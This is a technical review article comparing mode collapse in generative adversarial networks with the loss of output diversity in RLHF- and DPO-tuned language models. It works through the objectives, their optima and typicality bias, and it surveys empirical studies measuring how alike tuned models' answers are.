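# What research on generative adversarial networks does and does not teach about collapse in preference fine-tuning

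## How GANs and preference fine-tuning work, and how their parts correspond

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained against each other so that one learns to produce new samples, usually images, that resemble a training set. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). Preference fine-tuning is a newer method that takes a model that already works, typically a large language model, and trains it further on judgements of which of two outputs is better. Developers of chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude have relied on it.

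GANs have a reputation for dropping whole kinds of output, training unstably and being hard to evaluate. Preference-tuned models show failures that look similar, and researchers often describe them with terms from GAN research, especially "mode collapse". A mode here is one distinct kind of acceptable output, such as a digit class, a visual style or a line of argument. Whether mode collapse has the same mechanism in both cases depends on how the two methods are built.

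### The GAN game

The first network, the generator, takes a vector of random numbers z and turns it into a sample G(z), so that fresh noise gives a fresh image. The second, the discriminator, takes a sample x and returns a number D(x) between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that x came from the training data rather than from the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues likened the pair to counterfeiters and police. Both networks train on one quantity, the value function:

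V(D, G) = E_data[log D(x)] + E_noise[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E means an average, over real samples in the first term and over random noise in the second. Discriminator updates increase V by raising the scores of real samples and lowering those of generated ones, while generator updates decrease V. Training alternates between the two, with k discriminator updates for every generator update. The original experiments used k = 1.

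Suppose the training set holds handwritten digits, half of them 1s and half 7s, and the generator draws both perfectly well but produces a 1 nine times out of ten. For any fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

D⋆(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_gen(x))

where p_data and p_gen are the probabilities of x under the data and under the generator. A 1 therefore scores 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), about 0.36, and a 7 scores 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), about 0.83. The 7s look more "real" only because the generator makes too few of them, and its next update moves it towards them. V stands at −1.18 in this position. It falls to its minimum, −log 4 or about −1.39, when the generator draws the two digits equally often, and at that point the best discriminator can do no better than 0.5 on everything.

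Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, against an optimal discriminator, the generator reaches the global minimum of its loss if and only if its distribution equals that of the data. The proof assumes that the generator can represent any distribution. Real training adjusts the weights of a finite network, so the guarantee no longer applies.

In practice the generator rarely trains on V itself. Its early samples are poor, so the discriminator rejects them with high confidence, and log(1 − D(G(z))) is then almost flat. If D is a sigmoid applied to a raw score, the slope of this term with respect to that score has size D, which is only 0.01 for a sample rated 0.01. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed maximising log D(G(z)) instead, whose slope is 1 − D, or 0.99 for the same sample. This non-saturating loss keeps the same fixed point and gives the generator a strong gradient when the discriminator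 rejects its samples. They chose it for purely practical reasons, and it makes the game no longer zero-sum.

The generator has no direct access to the training data and learns about real images only through the discriminator's scores. Goodfellow (2016), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, described this as a strange kind of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and receives a numerical reward. It is strange because the generator receives the gradient of the reward as well as its value, and because the reward function changes as the discriminator learns.

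### Two directions of KL divergence

Both fields measure the distance between distributions with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = E_p[log(p(x) / q(x))]

KL divergence is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise, and it is not symmetric. Forward KL, KL(target ‖ model), averages over the target's samples, so the penalty is huge wherever the target has probability and the model has almost none. Reverse KL, KL(model ‖ target), averages over the model's own samples, so the heavy penalty falls on outputs that the target makes very unlikely. In the digits example, a model that draws only 1s has a reverse KL of log 2, about 0.69, to the half-and-half target. Its forward KL is infinite because the target contains 7s and the model gives them zero probability.

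Goodfellow's illustration of the difference between forward and reverse KL has become standard. The target is a mixture of two well-separated bell curves (Gaussians), and the model is a single bell curve, which cannot match both. Minimising forward KL gives a wide curve that spans both peaks and puts much of its mass between them, where the target has almost none. Minimising reverse KL gives a narrow curve that fits one peak, which can be either, and misses the other. Forward KL is therefore usually called "mass-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking".

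The description of forward KL as mode-covering and reverse KL as mode-seeking depends on the model being too simple to match the target. If the model can match the target exactly, both divergences reach zero at that match. The labels can also mislead when the model has more than one mode. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates this with a model that has an "old" mode for existing knowledge and a "new" mode for the task in training. In that example, minimizing forward KL pulls mass away from the old mode, while minimizing reverse KL can shift the new mode into place without changing the old one.

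Ordinary supervised training, which raises the probability of the examples in a dataset, minimises forward KL. With an optimal discriminator, the GAN game minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence rather than either direction of KL. This is the average of two KL divergences, that of the data distribution and that of the generator's distribution, each measured from an equal mixture of the two.

### From preference pairs to an objective

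The standard form of preference fine-tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes its usual phases. A pretrained language model first undergoes supervised fine-tuning on good demonstrations. The resulting model then produces pairs of responses to the same prompt, and people choose the one they prefer from each pair. A reward model, a network that gives any response a single score, learns from these choices. Finally, reinforcement learning tunes the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

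The step from marks to scores rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. For a fixed prompt, write r(a) for the score of response a. Then

P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). Put as odds, a beats b by exp(r(a) − r(b)) to 1. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a gap of 0.41 means odds of 3 to 2. Only the gap counts: adding the same constant to every response to a prompt changes no prediction. As Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, explained, the formula is what one gets if each comparison adds independent random noise (of a type known as Gumbel) to two fixed ratings and picks the larger. Disagreement between people thus enters as noise around one shared scale, which is a strong assumption. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed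 as Bayesian inference*, cite two RLHF projects in which annotators agreed with one another only 68 and 72 per cent of the time.

Training the reward model means minimising −log σ(r(a) − r(b)) over pairs of responses in which people preferred a to b. The reward model often starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model, with one extra layer to output the score.

The model under tuning goes by the name of policy, written π, and π(y) is the probability it gives to response y. A frozen copy of the starting model serves as the reference model, π_ref. RLHF then maximises

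J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

or expected reward minus β times the reverse KL from policy to reference. A large β holds the policy close to where it began, and a small β restrains it weakly. Rafailov and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it trained on, and without a penalty the policy would lose its variety. Korbak and colleagues made the second reason precise. With the penalty removed, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. This would happen even with a flawless reward model and perfect exploration, because expected reward alone gives no credit for variety.

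Text consists of discrete tokens, so the reward's gradient cannot flow back through sampled words the way the discriminator's gradient flows back through a GAN's generated pixels. RLHF therefore uses a reinforcement learning algorithm, traditionally proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which needs only the reward's score and not its gradient. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as a unit test or a known answer. If RLVR keeps the KL penalty, the objective J is the same, so everything that follows from J still applies.

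### The optimum and the odds formula

The best possible policy under J has a closed form, and Rafailov and colleagues gave the derivation in full. Writing out the KL term gives

J(π) = E_π[r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the fraction:

J(π) = −β · E_π[log(π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)))]

The denominator is almost a probability distribution but does not sum to one. Let Z be its sum over all possible responses, and define

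π⋆(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting π⋆ leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π⋆)

Because Z does not depend on π, maximising J is the same as minimising KL(π ‖ π⋆), which is zero exactly when π equals π⋆. The optimum is the reference probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled to sum to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with Lagrange multipliers and describes it as an exponential tilt of the base policy by the reward. Korbak and colleagues interpret this formula as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

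The distribution π⋆ is the target distribution of preference fine-tuning, what the policy would become if training succeeded completely. Dividing its formula for one response by its formula for another removes Z, which is just as well, since nobody can cheaply sum over every possible response:

π⋆(a) / π⋆(b) = (π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)) · exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

At the optimum, the odds between two responses are the reference odds times exp(reward difference/β). If the rewards follow the Bradley-Terry model, exp(r(a) − r(b)) is the odds that people prefer a to b, so the multiplier is those odds raised to the power 1/β. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, a and b, the reference model produces a 20 per cent of the time and b 80 per cent, and people prefer a by 3 to 2.

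| β | Multiplier on the odds of a | Odds of a to b at the optimum | Probability of a at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.375 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.56 | 36% |
| 0.1 | 57.7 | 14.4 | 94% |

The two lower values of β are realistic, since Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. If the two rewards were equal, the multiplier would be 1 at every β, and the odds would be the same as under the reference model.

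RLHF involves two reverse KL divergences that are easy to confuse. The objective includes KL(π ‖ π_ref), which measures distance from the starting point, while training implicitly minimises KL(π ‖ π⋆), which measures distance from the target. Changing the penalty also changes the target, so "mode-seeking" is at best a partial description of what RLHF does. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* points out that the reward, reference model, type of regulariser and β jointly determine the target distribution's shape. In practice, as Korbak and colleagues concluded, a tuned model can go wrong in two separable ways: the target may be bad, or training may miss it.

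*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) describes a case where the objective's optimum is exactly the desired distribution. That distribution is a mixture of two Gaussians, which the reference model weights wrongly, and the reward is the logarithm of the correction needed at each point. Because the optimum keeps both modes, the form of the objective does not force either one to vanish.

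### DPO: the same objective as a classification loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, dispenses with the separate reward model and with reinforcement learning. It turns the formula for the optimum around to give the reward in terms of the policy:

r(y) = β log(π⋆(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z

Put this into the Bradley-Terry model, where only the difference of two rewards matters, and β log Z drops out. What remains is a prediction about preferences that contains only the policy and the reference model, and one can fit it to the data directly. For a prompt where people preferred a to b, the DPO loss is

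L_DPO = −log σ( β log(π(a) / π_ref(a)) − β log(π(b) / π_ref(b)) )

averaged over all pairs in the dataset. This is the reward model's own loss with β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) in place of the score, a quantity known as the implicit reward.

At the start of training, the policy and reference are the same, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Each gradient step pushes up the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with the most weight on pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order. If the policy doubles the probability of a and halves that of b, the loss at β = 0.1 falls only to 0.63. To express a 3-to-1 preference at that β, the policy must multiply the odds of a over b by 3 to the tenth power, which is 59,049. The loss depends only on this relative change, so it can be just as low when both probabilities fall, provided b's falls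 further.

RLHF and DPO have the same optimum under the Bradley-Terry assumption, but they train differently. RLHF samples new responses from the policy throughout training and scores them. The original version of DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, sampled beforehand from the reference model where possible. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) states both objectives in the same form as above and catalogues many DPO variants, including online ones.

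### Generator and policy, discriminator and reward model

The generator naturally corresponds to the policy, since both produce samples. The discriminator corresponds to the reward model, since both learn from data to score samples, and their scores are used to train the generator or policy. The correspondence is looser in DPO, where the policy supplies its own implicit reward, so one network fills both roles. Offline DPO also never scores newly generated samples during training.

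For one kind of GAN, Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016) proved a link to reinforcement learning in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*. They started from inverse reinforcement learning, which uses an expert's demonstrations to infer the cost that the expert seems to be minimising. The maximum-entropy version assumes that the probability of a behaviour is proportional to exp(−cost). Guided cost learning, an algorithm for this version, alternates between fitting the cost to the demonstrations and training a sampler to produce low-cost behaviour while keeping that behaviour as varied as possible.

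Finn and colleagues then took a GAN whose generator has a density q(x) that one can compute, and built that density into the discriminator:

D(x) = p̃(x) / (p̃(x) + q(x)), with p̃(x) = exp(−c(x)) / Z

In this discriminator, only the cost c and the constant Z remain to be learned. They proved that the best Z is the estimate guided cost learning uses, and that the gradient of the discriminator's loss with respect to the cost equals the gradient in inverse reinforcement learning. They also proved that the generator's loss (the sum of the original and non-saturating versions) is E_q[c(x)] + E_q[log q(x)] plus a constant, which is the sampler's loss in guided cost learning. Training a GAN with this discriminator is therefore the same algorithm as guided cost learning.

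A line of algebra connects that last expression to RLHF. Divide the objective J by −β and it becomes

E_π[−r(y)/β − log π_ref(y)] + E_π[log π(y)]

This is the generator loss from Finn and colleagues with the cost set to −r(y)/β − log π_ref(y). Training the policy in RLHF is therefore equivalent to training a GAN's generator against a fixed discriminator. In the theorem, however, the cost keeps learning by comparing demonstrations with the generator's latest samples, whereas an RLHF reward model usually learns once, from preference comparisons. So the equivalence supports applying GAN results to RLHF when they concern a generator facing a fixed discriminator, but not when they concern two networks learning at once.

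Pfau and Vinyals (2016), in *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods*, offered a looser comparison. In an actor-critic method, an actor chooses actions, a critic learns to predict the reward they will bring, and the actor uses those predictions to improve. They described an environment in which an actor-critic method becomes a GAN. The actor paints an image, and the environment then shows, at random, either that image or a real one. It gives a reward of 1 if the image was real and 0 if not. The actor must not know which image appears, or it could pass the real one along. A few adjustments, such as skipping the actor's update when the image was real, make the match exact.

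The actor cannot affect its reward in this environment. The critic has no information about this, so it assigns high value to whatever features go with real images. The actor then moves towards those features, and the critic lowers their value. Pfau and Vinyals attribute the adversarial behaviour to this cycle. In RLHF the response does determine the reward, so this source of conflict is missing. PPO does have a critic, but it is a third network, separate from the policy and the reward model, and it only predicts the reward model's scores. Liu and colleagues list several newer algorithms that do without it.

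### Four differences

The reward model is usually frozen, unlike a GAN's discriminator. In the digits example, if the discriminator stopped learning when a 7 scored 0.83 and a 1 scored 0.36, the generator would score highest by drawing only 7s. In a working GAN, the discriminator's next updates lower the score of a 7 as 7s become common. A frozen reward model gives the thousandth copy of a response the same score as the first, and only the KL penalty depends on how often the policy produces it. Freezing the reward model rules out cycling between two learners, but the policy can still exploit the reward model's fixed errors, a problem known as over-optimisation.

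The probability that the policy gives a response can be computed by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it. The KL penalty and the DPO loss both rely on this, and Finn and colleagues had to require that their generator's probabilities be computable too. An ordinary GAN generator can only be sampled. Goodfellow and colleagues listed the lack of an explicit representation of the generator's distribution among the method's main disadvantages, and they had to estimate likelihoods by fitting a smoothed density to generated samples.

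The policy starts from a capable pretrained model, while a GAN's generator typically starts from random weights and must learn every mode through the discriminator. At the optimum, the formula only reweights what the reference model already produces, so the policy can keep or lose variety but not gain it. A response that is extremely rare under the reference model needs a very large reward advantage to become common. It is therefore natural to compare a tuned model's variety with that of the model it started from.

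A GAN is trained to reproduce the data distribution, so by its objective a missing mode is always an error. Preference fine-tuning deliberately changes the distribution to favor preferred outputs, so some narrowing is intended. Rafailov and colleagues remarked that if half of all people believe a misconception, nobody wants a model to assert it in half of its answers. How much narrowing is too much depends on the task. Korbak and colleagues conceded that for a translation or a summary one may care only about the single best output, but added that a full distribution still helps, for instance in measuring the model's uncertainty.

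### Mode collapse and training collapse

Mode collapse means that a model produces far fewer modes than the data or the starting model contains. Goodfellow wrote that complete collapse, in which many different noise inputs lead to the same output, is rare, but that partial collapse is common. In partial collapse, a generator may produce images that share the same colours and textures, or that show one dog from several angles. Each image may be excellent, so the fault is visible only across many samples.

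In training collapse, a model's output quality breaks down as training continues, and a single sample can be enough to reveal it. Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler variant of DPO that raises the log-probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones, but doesn't weight the pairs as DPO does. When asked to summarise a forum post, the resulting model wrote the word "when" over and over.

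The literature does not always distinguish lost diversity from lost fluency. Korbak and colleagues use "distribution collapse" for both, and the measures they list for it include entropy and the frequency of repetitions. A model that writes the same superb poem for every request and a model that keeps repeating the word "when" would both do badly on those measures.

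## Missing kinds of output: what was observed in GANs and in preference-tuned models

Partial collapse in a GAN is hard to detect because someone looking at a page of sharp, varied images cannot easily notice what is missing.

### Object classes that image GANs leave out

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, found a way to list the object classes missing from a GAN's output. They used a segmentation network, which assigns each pixel of an image to a class such as sky, tree or person. They ran it on a GAN's training photographs and on a large batch of its output, then compared the area each class covered. People, cars and fences took up a much smaller share of the images generated by a GAN trained on church photographs than of its training set.

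They then took individual photographs and searched for the internal activations that would make the generator reproduce each one as closely as possible. The church was recognisable in the result, but plausible background replaced a person or a fence in front of it. So the generator's problem with people was more that it left them out than that it drew them badly, and the image still looked normal without them.

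### Early reports from language models

Losses in preference-tuned models are harder to count than objects missing from GAN images, such as fences. The web page *Generative AI mode collapse* lists language models that drift into rhyme when users want unrhymed verse, language models that cannot produce random numbers, and image models with a recognisable style. It also suggests that developers tolerate these losses because tuning improves the default output and the losses show only across a large collection of outputs.

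*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) compared models after supervised fine-tuning with models after RLHF by PPO, on summarising forum posts and following instructions. It measured variety among responses to the same prompt and among responses to different prompts. When variety across prompts falls, summaries of unrelated posts become more alike. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026), both kinds of variety fell after RLHF in summarisation, on several lexical and semantic measures. In instruction following there was no meaningful difference. Because the comparison started from the supervised model, it could not show how much variety supervised fine-tuning had already removed.

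Overlooking that earlier stage had already led to one misdiagnosis. In 2022 the pseudonymous researcher Janus, in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, described how OpenAI's text-davinci-002 often gave the same few answers. When asked for a random number, it answered 97 disproportionately often. Janus and many readers attributed this to RLHF. OpenAI later disclosed that it had trained text-davinci-002 by imitation, on human demonstrations and on model outputs that raters had scored highly. Its successor, text-davinci-003, was the model trained with PPO.

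The correction means that a model can collapse without any reinforcement learning. It does not rule out human preferences as a cause, because raters still chose which samples the model would imitate. Imitating top-rated samples is also similar to reinforcement learning. If a model samples responses and is then trained to raise the log-probability of those with top marks, the first gradient step is the same, up to scale, as a basic reinforcement learning update with a reward of 1 for top marks and 0 for everything else.

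### Supervised fine-tuning can move variety either way

Skobelev and colleagues showed that imitation does not always narrow a model. They measured collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match, and divided the model's collision probability by that of the population it should imitate to get a ratio, R. An R above 1 means the model's answers vary too little, and an R below 1 means they vary too much. If a population splits evenly between two answers, two random people agree half the time. If a model gives one of those answers 90 per cent of the time, two of its answers match 82 per cent of the time, so R is 1.64. If instead the population splits 90 to 10 and the model 50 to 50, R is 0.61.

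For the choice of the next token, they broke down the expected ratio over repeated training runs as

E[R] = 1 + (variance + ‖b‖² + 2 p·b) / C(p)

where p is the vector of target probabilities, C(p) is the target's collision probability, and b is the model's average error. Variance between runs and squared error can only push R up. The last term is negative when the model underrates the target's common answers, and it can outweigh the other two, as it does for the 50-to-50 model above. Skobelev and colleagues also proved that the model's and the target's collision probabilities differ by at most √KL(target ‖ model). That is the forward KL which supervised training minimises, so a model that fits its data closely enough must end up with the variety of its data.

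They tested this on four small models from the Gemma and Qwen families, using answers from three large opinion surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the four had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. Beyond roughly 3,000 examples, every model's ratio stayed within 10 per cent of 1 on every survey. Smaller datasets could move the ratio away from 1. Qwen3.5-2B started closest to 1, but its ratio rose to 2.22 on one survey before it recovered. On human solutions to programming problems, both Qwen models began too varied and both Gemma models too uniform, with ratios from 0.74 to 1.64. Fine-tuning moved all four ratios towards 1.

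The targets in those experiments were varied answers from thousands of people, but supervised data for a chat assistant can be much narrower. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) follows Olmo 3, a family of open 7-billion-parameter models whose developers released checkpoints from every stage. Its Think line first learns from about 2.3 million reasoning traces, all written by two teacher models. The Instruct line starts from the Think model after that stage and trains on answers from a wider range of sources. Both lines then go through DPO and RLVR, while a third, RL-Zero, applies RLVR directly to the base model. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 responses to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how far apart they were in meaning. The table gives the changes in variety, in percentage points of the base model's level.

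| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | RLVR | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

DPO appears to remove little variety in the Think line, but by then there was little left to remove. In the Instruct line, broader supervised data first restored some of the variety that the two-teacher data had removed, and DPO then removed a large share of it. This fits Skobelev and colleagues' finding that supervised fine-tuning passes on the variety of its data, whether wide or narrow. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the supervised data, because the two lines also differ in their starting points and preference pairs. RL-Zero has the drawback of lower accuracy. Its variants solved between 50 and 61 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems at the first attempt, against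 93 per cent for Think.

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, found that short stories also became more predictable before any preference training. They used a model from another family to measure how surprising each token was in stories from each training stage of Zephyr, an open chat model. Relative to the base model's stories, surprise was 24.9 per cent lower after supervised fine-tuning and 24.0 per cent lower after DPO. For the OLMo-2 family the figures were 9.2 and 7.0 per cent. Predictable prose is not the same as repeated ideas, so the comparison is limited to timing.

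The format of a conversation may add to the effect. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that chat templates (the role markers and special tokens that surround a user's message) make answers more alike, even at high sampling temperatures. Karouzos and colleagues removed another part of the format, the written reasoning before the answer. This lowered accuracy on the harder tasks and did not restore variety.

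### How alike the answers of finished models are

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey of open-ended answers. The researchers collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and had more than 70 models answer 100 of them, 50 times per request. To compare two answers, they turned each into a vector that represents its meaning and took the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. A model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Qwen wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

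In the best-known example from Jiang and colleagues, 25 models wrote metaphors about time. The plotted results formed two clusters, a large one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined this evidence using the original answers of 43 models and new ones from 15 others, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They mainly object to the baseline. Jiang and colleagues had given the similarity of randomly paired answers, 0.1 to 0.2, as a reference for the scale, but any two sensible answers to the same request will be far more alike than that. Schaeffer and colleagues instead paired answers that respond to one request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per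 cent of them exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the effect is real but much smaller than it appears from the raw figures.

The two clusters were not confirmed either. In the new sample, 80.5 per cent of answers used a river and 13.6 per cent a weaver (an answer could contain several metaphors), with a long tail of other images. In the original data, the shares were 90.2 per cent for the river and 3.3 per cent for the weaver. This result is no better for the models, since it leaves one dominant metaphor instead of two. However, time was among the least varied of the twelve topics tested, and nobody knows how often people would write about a river, one of the oldest metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdworkers but discarded it as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most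 of the submissions.

In the new sample, which covers newer models, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity of 0.805, in line with the 2025 result.

Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open, and their candidates include pretraining data, alignment and contamination. The agreement between models suggests that the cause is something they have in common. In Goodfellow's illustration of reverse KL, a single bell curve can settle on either of two peaks. If chance decided which metaphor each model kept, some would use the river more often and others the thief, but nearly all of them use the river more often.

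### A preference for typical text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, proposed that annotators are part of the answer. Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and easy to process. If annotators reward familiar text for its own sake, the reward for a response y to a given prompt has the form

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

where r_true is the response's real quality and α is the strength of the bias. The log-probability under the reference model, here the base model, stands in for typicality. Put this reward into the formula for the optimal policy:

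π⋆(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp((r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)) / β)

Since exp((α/β) log π_ref(y)) is π_ref(y) to the power α/β, the two factors combine:

π⋆(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

The bias raises the reference odds between equally good responses to a power greater than one, whereas without it those odds would stay the same at every β. Suppose a prompt has three equally good answers, with reference probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. If α equals β, the optimal probabilities are the squares of these, rescaled to 78, 20 and 2 per cent. As β shrinks towards zero, the probability concentrates on the most typical answer. Even a perfect reward model and optimiser would not help, because they would reproduce the bias in the data.

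To measure α, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings, in which both responses had the same score for correctness. They tested whether the response to which a base model assigned the higher probability also got the higher score for helpfulness. It tended to, and α was 0.57 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with those from GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. In four more preference datasets, the preferred response was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance, though in one of them the judgements came from GPT-4 rather than people.

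Zhang and colleagues fitted α = 0.57 to the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the total over the whole response. If all responses are 100 tokens long, the matching coefficient on the total is 0.0057, and the exponent at β = 0.1 is only about 1.06. Putting 0.57 directly into the formula would give 6.7, which is wrong for a response of ordinary length. The bias can still matter a good deal. In the HelpSteer pairs, a difference of one standard deviation in typicality multiplied the odds of a higher helpfulness score by 1.42. At β = 0.1, the optimum raises that factor to the tenth power, which is about 33.

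It is less certain that all of this is bias. Equally correct answers can differ in quality, and clear writing may be both more probable and more helpful. Zhang and colleagues' measurements also suggest that preference data cannot be the whole cause. They tested the Tulu 3 models, another open family, on a poetry task and scored variety from 0 to 100 per cent. The base model scored 45.4 per cent, the model after supervised fine-tuning 20.8 and the model after DPO 10.8. About 70 per cent of the loss therefore occurred before training on preference pairs began.

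Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether tuned models themselves prefer typical text by having the model from each training stage of OLMo-2 and Zephyr judge which of two stories was better. They estimated that no tuned model's preference for the more predictable story exceeded its base model's by as much as one percentage point, although the data are consistent with an increase of about 5 points on the pairs that differed most in predictability. This is only indirect evidence against the typicality account, because the judges were the language models and not the reward models used to train them.

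If Zhang and colleagues are even partly right, tuned models and GANs lose variety for different reasons. The church photographs contained people, but the GAN failed to reproduce them. Preference data may contain few unusual answers, or may rate them poorly, so a policy that learned the data perfectly would still be narrow. Better optimisation would then bring a GAN's output closer to the variety of its data, but it could make a tuned model's output even less varied than its base model's. The tuning objective can also concentrate probability on fewer answers when the data are unbiased.

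### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues' remedy needs no training. If a tuned model gives the most typical response to any prompt, one can use a prompt whose typical response is itself varied. They ask the model for five responses, each with its probability, sampled at random from the full distribution or from its tails, and call this verbalized sampling. In creative writing, it raised variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over a direct request. On the poetry task, the Tulu model after DPO kept about two thirds of the base model's variety with this prompt, and less than a quarter without it. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities, the probabilities it gave were close to the states' frequencies in a large pretraining corpus, with a KL divergence of 0.12.

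It is unclear how much the probabilities contribute. Human raters scored the dissimilarity of pairs of jokes on a scale from 1 to 4. The average was 1.83 under direct prompting, 2.93 when the model was simply asked for five jokes, and 3.01 under verbalized sampling. The gap between the last two methods was larger for poems, where the plain list scored 2.07 and verbalized sampling 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that verbalized sampling did worse than a plain request on simple questions with many valid answers. When allowed up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8 per cent of the valid ones after a plain request for all answers, and 77.6 per cent with the original verbalized sampling prompt. Much of the benefit probably comes from having the model write each answer with the earlier ones in its context.

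Even rewording the prompt has some effect. Schaeffer and colleagues told models they were poets known for startling imagery, or asked them to avoid the metaphor most models would choose. Among answers they could classify, the share of the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35. The number of distinct ideas did not change significantly, and they did not test whether quality fell.

These results show that a tuned language model can often still produce the missing answers, although they have become improbable under ordinary prompts. In contrast, Bau and colleagues searched inside the GAN's generator for a way to draw the missing fence and did not find one.

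### When narrowing is wanted

Some of the lost variety consists of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety on six tasks with checkable answers, both among all responses and among the correct ones alone. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10 per cent of the drop in variety remained among correct answers, so almost all the lost variety was faulty code. On mathematics problems, 57 to 64 per cent of the drop remained. On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions about format, 83 per cent remained, so most of the narrowing there did not come from removing errors.

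Creative writing has no wrong answers for tuning to remove, but tuning still reduced variety as it improved judged quality. Sixteen stories from the base model contained the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories, compared with about 2.6 for sixteen from either the Think or the Instruct model. A language model acting as judge preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time. A tuned model is therefore the better choice for someone who wants one story, but may not be for someone who wants sixteen. Researchers who use a model to simulate survey respondents need the spread of answers, so a model that always gives the most common opinion is useless to them, even if it expresses that opinion well.

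Narrowing does the most harm when the dominant answer is false. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Karouzos and colleagues found that the majority answer from 16 attempts was less accurate than a single answer.

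## Why modes disappear: a GAN misses its optimum, a tuned model may reach a narrow one

The optimum of the GAN game contains every mode of the data in the right proportion, so a GAN that has lost modes has not reached that optimum. In preference fine-tuning, the optimum can itself be narrow, so a model can lose modes even when training works perfectly.

### The ring of Gaussians

Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, devised a test that makes mode collapse easy to see. They trained a small GAN on points in a plane that formed eight small Gaussian clusters around a circle, and plotted its samples as training went on. The generator put almost all its samples in one cluster, then moved to another, and kept moving around the circle without settling or spreading out.

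Goodfellow explains this by the order of two operations. The GAN game asks for the generator that solves

min_G max_D V(D, G)

In this order the discriminator responds to the generator, so a generator that leaves out a cluster has a higher loss. Swapping the operations gives

max_D min_G V(D, G)

and now the generator responds to a fixed discriminator. Its best response is to turn every noise vector into the one point that the discriminator rates most likely to be real.

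Barnett (2018), in *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, proved that when the discriminator is fixed, the generator can reach its optimum by sending every noise input z to the same point. Several papers had asserted this without proof. Only the second term of the objective V, the average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over the noise, depends on the generator. This average is lowest when D(G(z)) is as high as possible for each z. Nothing in the average links one z to another, so the same point can be the best output for all of them.

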